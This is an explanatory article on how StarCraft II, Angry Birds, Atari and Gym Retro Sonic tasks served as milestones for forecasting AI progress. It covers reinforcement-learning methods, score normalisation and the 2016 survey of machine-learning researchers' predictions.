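# StarCraft II, Angry Birds, Atari and Gym Retro as milestones for forecasting AI progress

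## What a forecasting milestone is, and how game-playing programs learn

A forecasting milestone is a specified task that AI systems cannot yet do. People forecast when an AI system will first do it, then compare their forecasts with the actual date. Between 2016 and 2018, AI researchers and forecasters took several milestones from video games: StarCraft II, Angry Birds, the games of the Atari 2600 console, and the Sonic the Hedgehog levels in a contest that the AI company OpenAI ran on its Gym Retro software. The StarCraft, Angry Birds and Atari tasks are in *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. The group used the list in a survey of machine-learning researchers.

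### The four games

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, roughly a simplified war. The player sees part of a map from above, and much of the map is hidden until her units scout it. She uses a mouse and keyboard to give orders to gather resources, construct buildings, raise an army and destroy the opponent's forces. Players act at the same time instead of taking turns, so speed helps. The result is a win or a loss.

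In Angry Birds, the player uses a catapult to shoot birds at pigs sheltering in a tower of blocks. The player chooses the angle and force of each shot and, for some birds, when to trigger a special effect in flight. Destroying all the pigs clears the level, and the player earns points for destroying pigs and blocks and for having birds left over.

The Atari 2600 is a home console from 1977 with more than 500 games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that lets a program play dozens of them. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and a joystick with one button allows 18 actions. Each game keeps its own score. In Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and earns points for each brick.

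Gym Retro serves a similar purpose for later consoles. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes a Sonic benchmark that gives the player a colour image of 320 by 224 pixels and the console's buttons, of which only a few combinations (run, crouch, jump) matter much. The benchmark replaces the game's own points with a score of up to 9,000 for getting to the far end of the level and up to 1,000 more for getting there fast.

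### What a forecast needs

If a researcher predicts that machines will outdo people at everything by 2060, nobody can check the prediction until 2060. Forecasts of nearer events partly solve this problem, because if a forecaster is badly wrong about the next five years, there is some reason to doubt her predictions about the next fifty. Katja Grace of AI Impacts had a related use in mind when she asked readers to suggest tasks for the survey in *Concrete AI tasks bleg* (2016). She wanted tasks that AI could not yet do but might do before it surpassed humans at everything, some almost within reach and some very hard, "to better chart the murky path ahead".

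It is uncertain how well accuracy on near-term questions carries over to distant ones, and the best available test is discouraging. In 2022 a tournament asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about threats to humanity over the century. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 questions had known outcomes, and accuracy on those had almost no correlation with beliefs about the long-run risks. Near-term accuracy therefore gives little help in choosing between the alarmed forecasters and the calm ones.

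A forecast that anyone can check needs careful wording. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, ask question writers to define their terms, give explicit dates and think through edge cases. They also recommend the psychologist Philip Tetlock's test of whether a clairvoyant looking into the future could say definitively that the event did or did not happen. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because nobody has said how to tell such a goal from a supplied one. "Will a program beat the best StarCraft players?" is better, but a clairvoyant would still need to know which players, over how many matches, and whether the program may click faster than a human can.

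*Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists "hardcoded knowledge" among the terms that can mean many different things. The Atari milestone relies on a similar term, since it rules out game-specific knowledge. The guide also uses Angry Birds as an example of what it calls a trivial pathway. If few people are working on the game, the date of a superhuman player depends mainly on whether someone with enough money and competence decides to try. A forecaster could then get the date right by guessing laboratories' plans, without knowing why the game is hard.

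The forecast is either a probability by a deadline ("30% by the end of 2020") or a date. A forecaster who assigns a probability to each year provides both kinds of forecast. Her median is the year by which she gives the event a 50% chance, and readers can also work out the chance she gave it by any other year.

The last step is resolution, which means judging whether and when the event happened as worded. Metaculus reserves this judgement for its own administrators rather than question writers. Who decides matters because an achievement can meet a milestone's wording but not its intent, or the reverse.

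Once questions have resolved, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each question, take the probability p that the forecaster gave and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of (p − o)² over all the questions, and lower is better. For a forecast of 70%:

- the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- the event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

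Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. AI systems reached gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this only a 2.3% chance, which scores about 0.95, close to the worst possible. The subject experts' 8.6% scores about 0.84. But one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Even perfectly calibrated 70% forecasts fail three times in ten, and telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes many resolved questions, far more than four games provide.

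### How a program learns from the screen

Most of the programs that attempted these milestones used reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Risi and Preuss (2020), in *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond*, contrast it with supervised learning, where the training data contain the correct answer for each case. In reinforcement learning, the program receives only the score.

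In Breakout, the program receives an observation (the screen as a grid of pixel values) and picks an action, such as moving the paddle left. An emulator, which is software that imitates the console, runs the game forward a moment and returns the next image and a reward (the change in score), and the cycle repeats. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and the program learns by changing its policy to collect more reward. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) point out in *From Pixels to Actions* that human players bring a lot of knowledge to the game that the program starts without, even something as basic as how a ball bounces off a wall.

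Delayed rewards make learning harder. A good movement of the paddle earns no reward until the ball has travelled back up to the bricks, and in some games thousands of steps separate an action from its reward. One approach is to estimate the value of each action, written Q(s, a), which is the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), slightly below 1, so later rewards count for slightly less. With good estimates, the policy is simply to take the action with the highest value.

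A table of values for every possible screen would be impossibly large, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to estimate them. They shrank each screen to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and fed in the last four images together, since a single image does not show which way the ball is moving. The network was convolutional, meaning it applied learned filters that detect local patterns in a grid (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). It output an estimated value for each action the game allowed.

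At the start these numbers are worthless. The program improves them by comparing each estimate with a slightly better informed one, made a step later:

target = reward + γ × (highest estimated value in the next situation)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the network estimates the value of "left" at 2.0. The program moves left and gains 1 point, and the network estimates the value of the best action in the new situation at 1.5. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485. The original estimate was 0.485 below the target, so the training procedure adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the square of that error. The target is partly an estimate too, since the program observed the 1-point reward but the 1.5 came from the network. Over millions of repetitions, the estimated values of earlier actions come to reflect the real rewards they led to.

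A program that always chose the action it currently rated best might never find a better one, so Mnih and colleagues had it act at random part of the time. At first every action was random, and the share fell over the first million frames (single screen images) to one in ten. They also stored the most recent million steps of play and trained the network on random samples from that store. Consecutive frames are nearly alike, and a network that learned only from the latest ones could get caught in a feedback loop. If it came to favour moving left, for example, most of its new experience would come from the left of the screen.

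Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and settings for all seven games in that study, and did not build in the rules of any of them. They trained a separate network on each game, so they reused the learning method but no skill carried over from one game to the next. Other programs use policy-gradient methods, which train a network to output a probability for each action, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected.

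### Comparing scores across games

Points in one Atari game mean nothing in another. Researchers therefore rescale them to a human-normalised score, on which random play is 0% and a chosen human tester is 100%:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent" is the program's score. In an invented example, random play earns 200 points, the human tester earns 1,200 and the program earns 950. The program's normalised score is 100 × (950 − 200) / (1,200 − 200) = 75%. If the program earned 3,200 points, its normalised score would be 300%.

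The 100% mark is a fixed number from one set of tests on professional players, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the same figures. The mark depends heavily on who is tested. In the submarine game Seaquest, the professional reference is 42,054.7 points, while the beginner whom Bellemare and colleagues tested averaged 156. On a scale where the professional scores 100%, that beginner scores about 0.2%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate tests, but "human level" in Seaquest clearly means the level of a very good player.

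The opposite happens where the human reference is low. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the professional 30.5, a gap of 28.8, so a program that scored 400 would get a normalised score of about 1,380%. Scores this large can make a mean over many games misleading. Suppose a program has normalised scores of 10%, 40%, 80%, 120% and 2,000% on five games. Its mean is 450%, which suggests play far beyond human level, but it loses to the human on three of the five games. The median, the middle score, is 80%. Bellemare and colleagues met this problem in their own results, where one method looked dramatically better than the rest on average because of a single game, Zaxxon.

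The median can also hide failures. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that a program can score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. *The Reactor* (2017) notes that on the hard adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, scores of zero and 2,500 points count the same towards a typical median, because both are below the human score. Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) recommends measuring scores against the human world record and capping them there. All these summaries are for comparing programs. A milestone that requires a program to win at every Atari game depends on its worst game, which a mean can obscure and a median or an interquartile mean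 can leave out.

### Skill, speed of learning and generalisation

The meaning of a high score depends on how much the program practiced beforehand and on what material. The StarCraft milestone and the all-games Atari milestone test peak skill, which is how well a program plays at the end of training, however long that takes. Programs commonly practice on the Atari games for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second.

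Speed of learning, or sample efficiency, is how much play a program needs to reach a given level. AI Impacts gave it a separate milestone, which allows only twenty minutes of practice on a game. The Atari 100k benchmark, which Agarwal and colleagues used as their case study, allows two to three hours.

A program generalises if it does well on levels or games it was not trained on. Even a highly skilled program may fail to do this. Risi and Preuss report that a program trained to expert level at Breakout fails completely if someone changes the paddle's size slightly or shifts its position. Nichol and colleagues complained that researchers habitually "train on the test set" by reporting scores on the same games their programs had practised. The Angry Birds milestone avoids this by requiring new levels, and the Sonic benchmark by reserving 11 of its 58 levels for testing.

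The Sonic benchmark does not isolate generalisation, though. Nichol and colleagues let a program keep learning during the test, for a million steps (about eighteen hours of game time) on each new level, and averaged its score over the whole period. The score therefore reflects how quickly the program learns the new level as well as what it learned on the training levels. There were also few training levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that programs struggled to generalise from so few, and that progress was hard to measure.

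## Why these games were chosen as tests, 2009 to 2016

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by calculation. Risi and Preuss write that board game programs in that period usually combined a search method, alpha-beta pruning, with extremely specialised rules of thumb. The program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores each position it reaches, and skips any line of play that cannot change its choice. Most of the chess knowledge is in the scoring formula. People decided how much a safe king or an extra bishop was worth, and none of that work helps a machine play any other game.

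The win left open whether a machine could learn an unfamiliar task by itself, so researchers looked for tests that a team could not pass just by programming in what it already knew. Atari required the same program to play dozens of different games. Angry Birds had levels that nobody had seen before. StarCraft had so many possible situations that hand-written rules had not yet produced an expert player.

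Risi and Preuss report that advocates also defended video games as cheap, simplified stand-ins for real-world tasks. DeepMind, Google's AI company, gave another reason when it released its StarCraft II tools in 2017. It wanted games that humans play well and that nobody had designed for AI research, so that researchers would not be setting their own benchmark.

### Atari and the random draw

When Bellemare and colleagues introduced the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets programs play Atari games, they argued that a handful of adjustable benchmark problems cannot measure general ability. A method may come to fit those problems, and its score doesn't show how much work an expert would need to do to adapt it to new ones. They wanted widely varied tasks that resembled situations a program might face in practice and came from an independent party.

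Researchers supplied most of the tasks in existing competitions, so the tests were not very independent. Many of those tasks also gave the program a ready-made description of the situation, including the location of each robot. Atari games, by contrast, came from companies that wanted to sell them to people, and a program that sees only the screen has to work out where things are.

Bellemare and colleagues started from the 381 Atari 2600 games that Wikipedia listed in July 2012. They kept those that had their own page and a single-player mode, ran on the software, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. They drew 50 test games at random from the remaining 123 and picked five more (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) as training games. Researchers were to adjust their methods on the training games and then run them on the test games, ideally only once.

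"Training games" here were the games researchers could use while developing their method. The researchers had to leave the test games alone, but the program still practised on each one for 5,000 episodes (an episode is one play-through, capped at five minutes) before its score counted. The procedure therefore tests whether a learning method works on games its designers did not have in mind, and a program can pass without carrying any skill from one game to another.

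"The Arcade Learning Environment" tested a method called DISCO, which looked for objects on the screen, sorted them into classes (in Freeway, cars and chickens) and recorded each object's position and velocity. DISCO did reasonably well on the five training games, but its performance fell dramatically on the unseen games, even though its approach seemed sensible for almost any video game. Researchers might never have noticed this drop if they had chosen their own test games.

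A random draw also supports conclusions about games outside the sample. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, relied on this draw when considering whether success on the usual 57 benchmark games implied that a program could play all Atari 2600 games. She saw no reason why the filters would have selected easy games. She still worried that after eight years of work on the same games, researchers might have developed methods that suited those games in particular, but she thought this was unlikely to matter much.

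The first results left plenty of room for progress. Learning programs beat trivial strategies, such as pressing random buttons or holding one button down, on 40 of the 55 games. In Tennis, the best strategy was to refuse to play, which avoided losing points. Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game that later became the standard example of hard exploration, seemed to need planning far beyond what these methods could do. Bellemare and colleagues still thought that good play across the console's games was attainable fairly soon, given new technical breakthroughs.

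### The deep Q-network

The programs in that study learned from hand-designed features, such as which colours appeared in which part of the screen. The deep Q-network, which DeepMind published in 2013 and extended in 2015, learned its own features from the pixels. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, still calls learning a policy directly from pixels a major achievement.

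In the 2013 version, the first layer of the network slides 16 filters, each covering 8 by 8 pixels, over the four stacked screen images. A second layer applies 32 filters to the output of the first, so it can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. A third layer of 256 units combines these patterns, and the last layer estimates the value of each available action. There are between 4 and 18 actions, depending on the game.

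Mnih and colleagues trained the network on 32 randomly chosen steps of past play at a time, moving each estimate towards its target. If the game ended at a step, the target was the reward alone, since no more rewards could follow. The program also repeated each chosen action for several frames. Running the emulator takes much less computing than choosing an action, so this let the program play several times more games.

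Mnih and colleagues also changed the rewards during training, counting every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1, whatever its size. Scores vary enormously between games, and this change allowed the same training settings to work on all of them. However, it also removed the difference between small and large prizes. If one route through a level leads to a single ten-point prize and another to a single thousand-point prize, the network receives the same reward for both.

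In 2013 the network beat an expert human player on three of seven games. Mnih and colleagues had picked the seven because they were popular, and three of them were among the five games on which Bellemare and colleagues had invited researchers to tune their methods. The 2015 version played 49 games, with 200 million frames of practice on each instead of 10 million. It outscored earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49, according to Kumaran and Hassabis. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced behind it and knocked out bricks from the back. Scores dropped severely when the researchers switched off the store of past play.

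A professional games tester provided the human comparison, practising each game for about two hours and then playing around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. According to the protocol Grace quotes, the tester used the same emulator at normal speed, with no sound and no pausing, saving or reloading. The comparison was fair in some respects, since neither side could hear the game, but it did not measure the best human play. Grace searched online for a few of the games and easily found higher scores, though those players may have had more than five minutes.

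Kumaran and Hassabis say that the network scored above 75% of the tester's level on more than half of the games. Other researchers counted 29 of the 49 games as human level or better, which appears to be the same result, with 75% of the tester's level counted as "human level". A milestone that requires a program to outperform testers is stricter than this 75% threshold.

The network did worst on games where reward depended on a long series of correct moves. It made almost no progress on Montezuma's Revenge, and on Frostbite it got less than 10% of the tester's score.

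### The argument from Frostbite

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) made Frostbite the best-known example of what the deep Q-network lacked. Lake, Ullman and colleagues, the cognitive scientists who wrote it, thought that people learn by building models of how the world works, and that neural networks of the time mostly learned to recognise patterns.

In the game, the player has to build an igloo before time runs out. She adds a piece each time she lands on a white ice floe, which then turns blue and stops adding pieces. The floes drift left or right, and she has to avoid the water, snow geese and bears. She must then reach the finished igloo safely. To succeed, she has to plan a series of sub-goals, moving from one floe to the next and heading for the igloo at the right moment.

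Lake and colleagues pointed out that the game helps the network by awarding points for each white floe, so the score marks out the sub-goals. Without those points, the network would have to jump around at random until it happened to finish an igloo. A person can see the igloo growing and work out what it is for.

Their main evidence was the amount of practice. The network trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, and reused each frame about eight more times on average. The tester practised for two hours. Improved versions of the network reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score, but slowly. The 83% version scored below 3.5% after two hours, about 19% after 116 hours and about 46% after 231 hours, while random play scores about 1.5%.

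Two of the paper's authors then tried the game after each watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. The tester had averaged 4,335 points. One author scored 3,520 after about five minutes of practice, 3,510 after ten and 7,810 after fifteen. The other began at 4,060 and reached 6,710 within twenty minutes. The experiment was informal and compared single sessions by two players with the tester's average, so it does not show that they had become better than the tester. But these limitations are too small to explain the gap between twenty minutes and hundreds of hours.

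The paper's list of alternative goals matters as much as its practice figures. A person who has learned Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, beat a friend narrowly, or touch every floe exactly once. The network's estimates all predict future points, so they are useless for a different goal until someone retrains the network. Knowledge of how the floes move and what kills the player would still apply under a new goal.

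One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to Frostbite after years of solving related problems, while the network starts from nothing, so the two are doing different tasks. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, since a machine that learns like a person needs that kind of prior knowledge too. The practice figures compare a person's upbringing plus twenty minutes of practice with an untrained network plus 924 hours, so they don't show which has the better learning procedure.

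The Atari question in the 2016 survey described Frostbite as a game that requires planning to achieve sub-goals. By then, the best network scored 96% of the tester's score on it. Frostbite remained a good example of slow learning, but other games had become the main obstacles to scoring highly on every Atari game.

### Angry Birds and unknown physics

Jochen Renz of the Australian National University helped to start the AIBIRDS competition in 2012, with the goal of a program that plays new Angry Birds levels at least as well as the best humans. Small children play the game successfully, but *AIBIRDS* (Renz, 2015) explains why it is hard for programs. A chess program can calculate exactly what the board will look like after a move, whereas an Angry Birds program can predict the result of a shot only by simulating it. An accurate simulation needs the mass, friction and density of every object,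 and the competition gives programs screenshots but not these values.

Renz told The Leader at the first Angry Birds contest that changing a shot by ten thousandths of a degree can give a completely different result (*In the wild world of Angry Birds man triumphs over machine*). One entrant, the data miner Felix Andrews, spent a month building a simulator that tried out possible shots and chose the best. This approach failed because his simulated world did not match the game's.

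The number of possible shots is another obstacle, because the release point and the moment for triggering a bird's special power are both practically continuous. If a program distinguished, say, 1,000 release points and 100 trigger times (invented numbers), it would have 100,000 options for one bird and 10²⁰ sequences for four. Board games usually offer around a hundred reasonable moves per turn or fewer.

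Renz divides playing Angry Birds into six problems: recognising objects, learning their properties, predicting what an action will do, choosing a good action, planning a sequence of actions, and deciding what order to play the levels in. He considered the game important because a machine that acts in the physical world has to solve the same problems.

The competition allowed more built-in knowledge than this reasoning might suggest. Its organisers gave every team a vision module with the known object types coded in, and a module that calculated how to hit a chosen point. New levels stopped teams from storing solutions, but teams could still write general tactics by hand. The winners in 2013 and 2014 both switched between several strategies, some of them very simple. A win at Angry Birds would therefore be good evidence of physical prediction only if someone also looked at how the program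 worked.

### StarCraft, from scripted bots to DeepMind

The original StarCraft came out in 1998 with a computer opponent that cheated by always knowing what the human was doing, which the game normally hides (Korzekwa 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*). From conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, Korzekwa gathered that a bot without this advantage could probably have beaten a beginner from the start. Progressing from that level to beating a strong professional took about two decades.

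Regular competitions gave bot writers a way to measure progress. The annual contest at the AIIDE conference began in 2010, and two others, one of them a student tournament, began in 2011, according to *StarCraft bots*, a guide to the field. *The Current State of StarCraft AI Competitions and Bots*, by Čertický and Churchill, describes how the bots played complete games of StarCraft: Brood War. In 2013, *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, by Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, called the game the unified test-bed for research on real-time strategy.

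Many of these bots were scripted, with hand-written rules for what to build and when to attack. The bots received information about the game as data and gave orders directly to individual units, so they did not have to interpret the screen or move a mouse.

On 4 November 2016 DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced that they would open StarCraft II to AI researchers. Vinyals (2016), in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, explained what made the game difficult. A player has to remember what her scouts found, perhaps for a long time, and her opponent keeps acting while she thinks. Even a simple goal, such as expanding her base to a new location, takes many mouse clicks, camera movements and decisions about resources, and she may not learn until much later whether the expansion was a good idea.

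Vinyals also saw that a program could win by issuing commands extremely fast. He wrote that such speed does not necessarily demonstrate intelligence, so programs would have to respect human limits on actions per minute. He expected programs to play directly from pixels eventually, but the new software would first offer a scripted interface and simplified, low-resolution images. Researchers could split these images into layers showing terrain, unit types or unit health, which would give a program a partly interpreted picture. He thought DeepMind was still a long way from challenging a professional player.

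He argued that the game formed a bridge to the messiness of the real world, and that the skills it required could ultimately transfer to real tasks. The announcement offered no evidence for this.

### The case against cheap simulators

Some researchers doubted how much a high game score proved, particularly on Atari. A program can run an emulated game quickly and as many times as needed, which few real tasks allow. The emulator that Bellemare and colleagues used could produce 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed. At that rate, 200 million frames take about nine hours, although training the network takes longer.

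Bellemare and colleagues' experiments show how much a program can gain from trying out actions in the emulator before choosing one. Their software makes this possible because it can save a game and return to it later. A complete search is impossible, since looking one second ahead with 18 actions per frame would take about 10⁷⁵ steps. But a search method that concentrated on promising actions scored 290,700 on Asterix, where the best learning program scored 987. Between them, two search methods beat the learning programs and the trivial strategies on 49 of 55 games, though they took about 15 seconds to choose each action and learned nothing about any game.

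The emulator was also deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point always led to the same result. Mnih and colleagues noted that earlier programs, trained on such repeating sequences by an evolutionary method, exploited design flaws in several games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes the deterministic Atari games as in some ways a best case for Q-learning. A program might also memorise a long series of successful moves. To guard against this, some researchers started test games from positions that human players had reached, and Lake and colleagues used scores from that stricter test in their Frostbite comparison.

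Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of the deep Q-network's success came from assumptions about images that its designers had built in. They put similar assumptions into much simpler, linear programs and claimed state-of-the-art results. If they were right, part of the network's advantage came from a way of describing the screen that happens to suit Atari games. A rule against game-specific knowledge does not exclude such a description, because it applies across the console's games.

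These objections do not apply equally to the other games. Angry Birds entrants had no exact simulator, as Andrews discovered, and could not see the physical quantities they needed to build one. StarCraft's hidden information prevents a player from searching ahead from the true position, but a laboratory can still run enormous numbers of practice games. In 2020, Risi and Preuss linked most of the field's famous successes to large companies with plenty of computing power and staff. They thought it possible but "utterly difficult" to transfer a complete solution for a game like StarCraft to a different domain.

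## The first dated forecasts, 2016 to 2018

By 2016 researchers could explain why these games were hard for machines, but few had said when they expected that to change. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) collected dated forecasts for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by writing to the 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied.

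The invitation offered payment and did not mention the subject, so people with strong opinions about the future of AI had no special reason to accept. Respondents were somewhat less senior than a sample of non-respondents, averaging 8.6 years in the field against 11.1. Seniority did not predict answers to the survey's main question, which was when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Whether it affected the game forecasts is unknown.

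### The five video-game tasks

Alongside the main question, Grace and colleagues asked about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. They developed the survey's questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers. Five of the milestones involve video games, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives their full wording. In paraphrase, the program must:

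- StarCraft II: beat the best human players "at least 50% of the time, given a video of the screen"
- Angry Birds: play new levels better than the best human players
- All Atari: outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, "using no game-specific knowledge"
- Half of Atari: outperform human novices on 50% of Atari games after only 20 minutes of practice, again without game-specific knowledge
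- Random game: given a computer game picked at random, which may be a hard one, reach roughly a beginner's standard in under 10 minutes of play (practice on other games beforehand is allowed)

Some task descriptions included background. Respondents who got the StarCraft task read that the game has a huge number of possible actions, hides enemies from view and rewards long-term plans such as surprise attacks. Those who got the half-of-Atari task read that the deep Q-network outperformed professional testers on 47% of games but needed hundreds of hours of play.

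The restrictions vary from task to task. A StarCraft program has to work from video, but it may issue commands much faster than any person could. An Angry Birds program may use any tactics its programmers write into it, while an Atari program may not. The phrase "all Atari games" could mean the few dozen that researchers normally used, the hundreds made for the Atari 2600, or the games for every Atari console.

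The StarCraft wording has also caused some confusion, because the sentence breaks off after "at least 50" in Grace and colleagues' table of milestones. Anyone who relies on the paper alone misses the requirement to play from video, which appears in the questionnaire that survives as AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*.

### What the researchers predicted

The pooled median is the year in which the combined forecast of all respondents reaches 50%. The last two columns give the median answers to two versions of the question, each asked of only some respondents.

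| Task | Respondents | Pooled median, years from 2016 | Median years until a 10 / 50 / 90% chance | Median chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 39 | 3 | 2 / 4 / 6 | 90 / 95 / 99.5% |
| StarCraft II | 24 | 6 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 70 / 90 / 99% |
| Half of Atari, 20 minutes' play | 33 | 6.6 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 40 / 75 / 95% |
| All Atari | 38 | 8.8 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 50 / 60 / 92.5% |
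| Random game, 10 minutes' play | 44 | 12.4 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 25 / 50 / 80% |

Counted from the survey date, the pooled medians are mid-2019 for Angry Birds, mid-2022 for StarCraft, around the end of 2022 for half of Atari, early 2025 for all Atari and late 2028 for the random game. Researchers expected the Angry Birds milestone to be reached before the ones for the World Series of Poker (3.6 years) and laundry folding (5.6 years). They expected the random game milestone to come later than a pop song good enough for the US Top 40 (11.4 years), even though the program only has to match a novice at the game.

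### Two ways of asking the same thing

Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probability question). The others estimated how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-year question). Someone with consistent beliefs should describe the same forecast either way.

Respondents usually gave later forecasts when asked for the chance by a fixed year than when asked for the year at a fixed chance. On the main question, about machines outdoing people at every task, those asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

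The gap was larger for the half-of-Atari task. The fixed-probability group's median date for a 90% chance was ten years away, while the fixed-year group's median chance within ten years was 40%. For all Atari games, both groups gave a 50% chance within ten years. The fixed-probability group put the chance at 90% within 15 years, while the fixed-year group put it at only 60% within 20 years.

Even the order of the Atari tasks depends on how the question was phrased. Respondents to the fixed-probability question expected half of Atari five years before all of Atari. Those given the fixed-year question thought half of Atari was less likely within ten years, at 40% against 50% for all of Atari. Each question was answered by a different, small group of people, so the survey is weak evidence about which task researchers thought was harder.

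AI Impacts (2017) reports the same tendency among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so it isn't limited to AI researchers. Nobody has established the cause, but one guess is that respondents take the numbers in the question as a hint. Someone who sees "10, 20 and 50 years" may conclude that a sensible answer is decades away. Grace and colleagues found earlier reports of the effect in the forecasting literature but no clear guidance on which question gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged over both.

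### From three answers to a curve

Years and probabilities can't be averaged directly. Grace and colleagues therefore converted each person's three answers into a curve showing the probability that the task would be feasible by any given year. They used the gamma distribution, which starts at zero, rises, and levels off towards 100%. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ (theta), and gives the probability by year t as:

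F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

The constant Γ(k) makes the curve level off at 1. A larger k makes the rise steeper relative to the length of the wait, and a larger θ stretches the curve over more years. The least-squares fit for each respondent uses the k and θ that minimise the sum of (p − F(t))² over her three answers, where p is the probability she gave for year t.

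Take an invented respondent whose answers match the medians for all Atari games: 10% by year 5, 50% by year 10 and 90% by year 15. Here are two possible curves for her:

| Year | Her answer | Curve with k = 3, θ = 3.74 | Curve with k = 6.3, θ = 1.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 53% |
| 15 | 90% | 76% | 87% |
| Sum of squared errors | | 0.021 | 0.002 |

The curve with k = 3 matches her middle answer exactly but rises too slowly afterwards. The other curve reaches 50% after about 9.7 years, slightly before the ten she gave. It misses each answer by about three percentage points, and no gamma curve does noticeably better by this measure. The Angry Birds medians of 2, 4 and 6 years have the same proportions, so the same shape fits them with θ reduced to 0.65.

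A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any two of a person's answers but generally not all three. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined such fits in a later round of the survey. In the worst cases, the procedure matched two answers and ignored the third. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Respondents never saw their curves, so they couldn't object. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three answers, the combined forecast hardly changed.

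Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities for each year to combine the curves. The pooled median is the year in which this average reaches 50%, and it can differ from what the typical respondent thinks. Suppose one person's curve is at 90% in year nine and two others' are at 30%. The average is 50%, so the pooled median is nine years, although two of the three think the task will probably still be out of reach. Something similar may have happened with all Atari games, where both groups' median answers put a 50% chance at ten years but the pooled median is 8.8. Adamczewski found that using the median of the curves instead of the mean changes the combined forecast considerably, and he was quite unsure which was better.

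The fixed-year question is also poorly suited to the near-term games, because its earliest date is ten years away. A respondent who gives Angry Birds a 90% chance within ten years might expect success in year two or year eight, and her answer doesn't show which. The timing within that decade therefore depends on the fitted curve. The simplest gamma curve through 90% at year ten, with k = 1, reaches 50% at about year three. This may be why the pooled median for Angry Birds is three years, while the people who had to name a date gave a median of four.

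### Few answers, and an event nobody can observe

Each respondent received four of the 32 tasks at random. StarCraft had 24 respondents, the fewest of any task. If they were split evenly between the two questions, the median of five years for a 50% chance comes from about a dozen people. For 12 randomly chosen researchers, the range from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest has a 96% chance of containing the median of the whole field. If opinions on StarCraft varied as much as opinions on AI generally did, that range would be several years wide.

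Random assignment also meant that a specialist in image recognition was as likely to get the StarCraft question as someone who wrote game-playing programs. So the answers are best read as the general expectations of machine-learning researchers in 2016.

Respondents predicted when each task would become "feasible", which the questionnaire defined to mean that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". They were to ignore whether any lab would choose to do so.

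This definition suits a game like Angry Birds, because respondents did not have to guess whether a rich laboratory would take an interest in it. But it makes the forecast harder to judge, because feasibility can't be observed directly. If a program beats the best players in 2024, the task was feasible by then and may have been for years. If no program ever does, the task may be very hard, or the large laboratories may have ignored it. The one-year allowance adds further uncertainty, since a winning program might not appear until mid-2023 even if the task becomes feasible in mid-2022.

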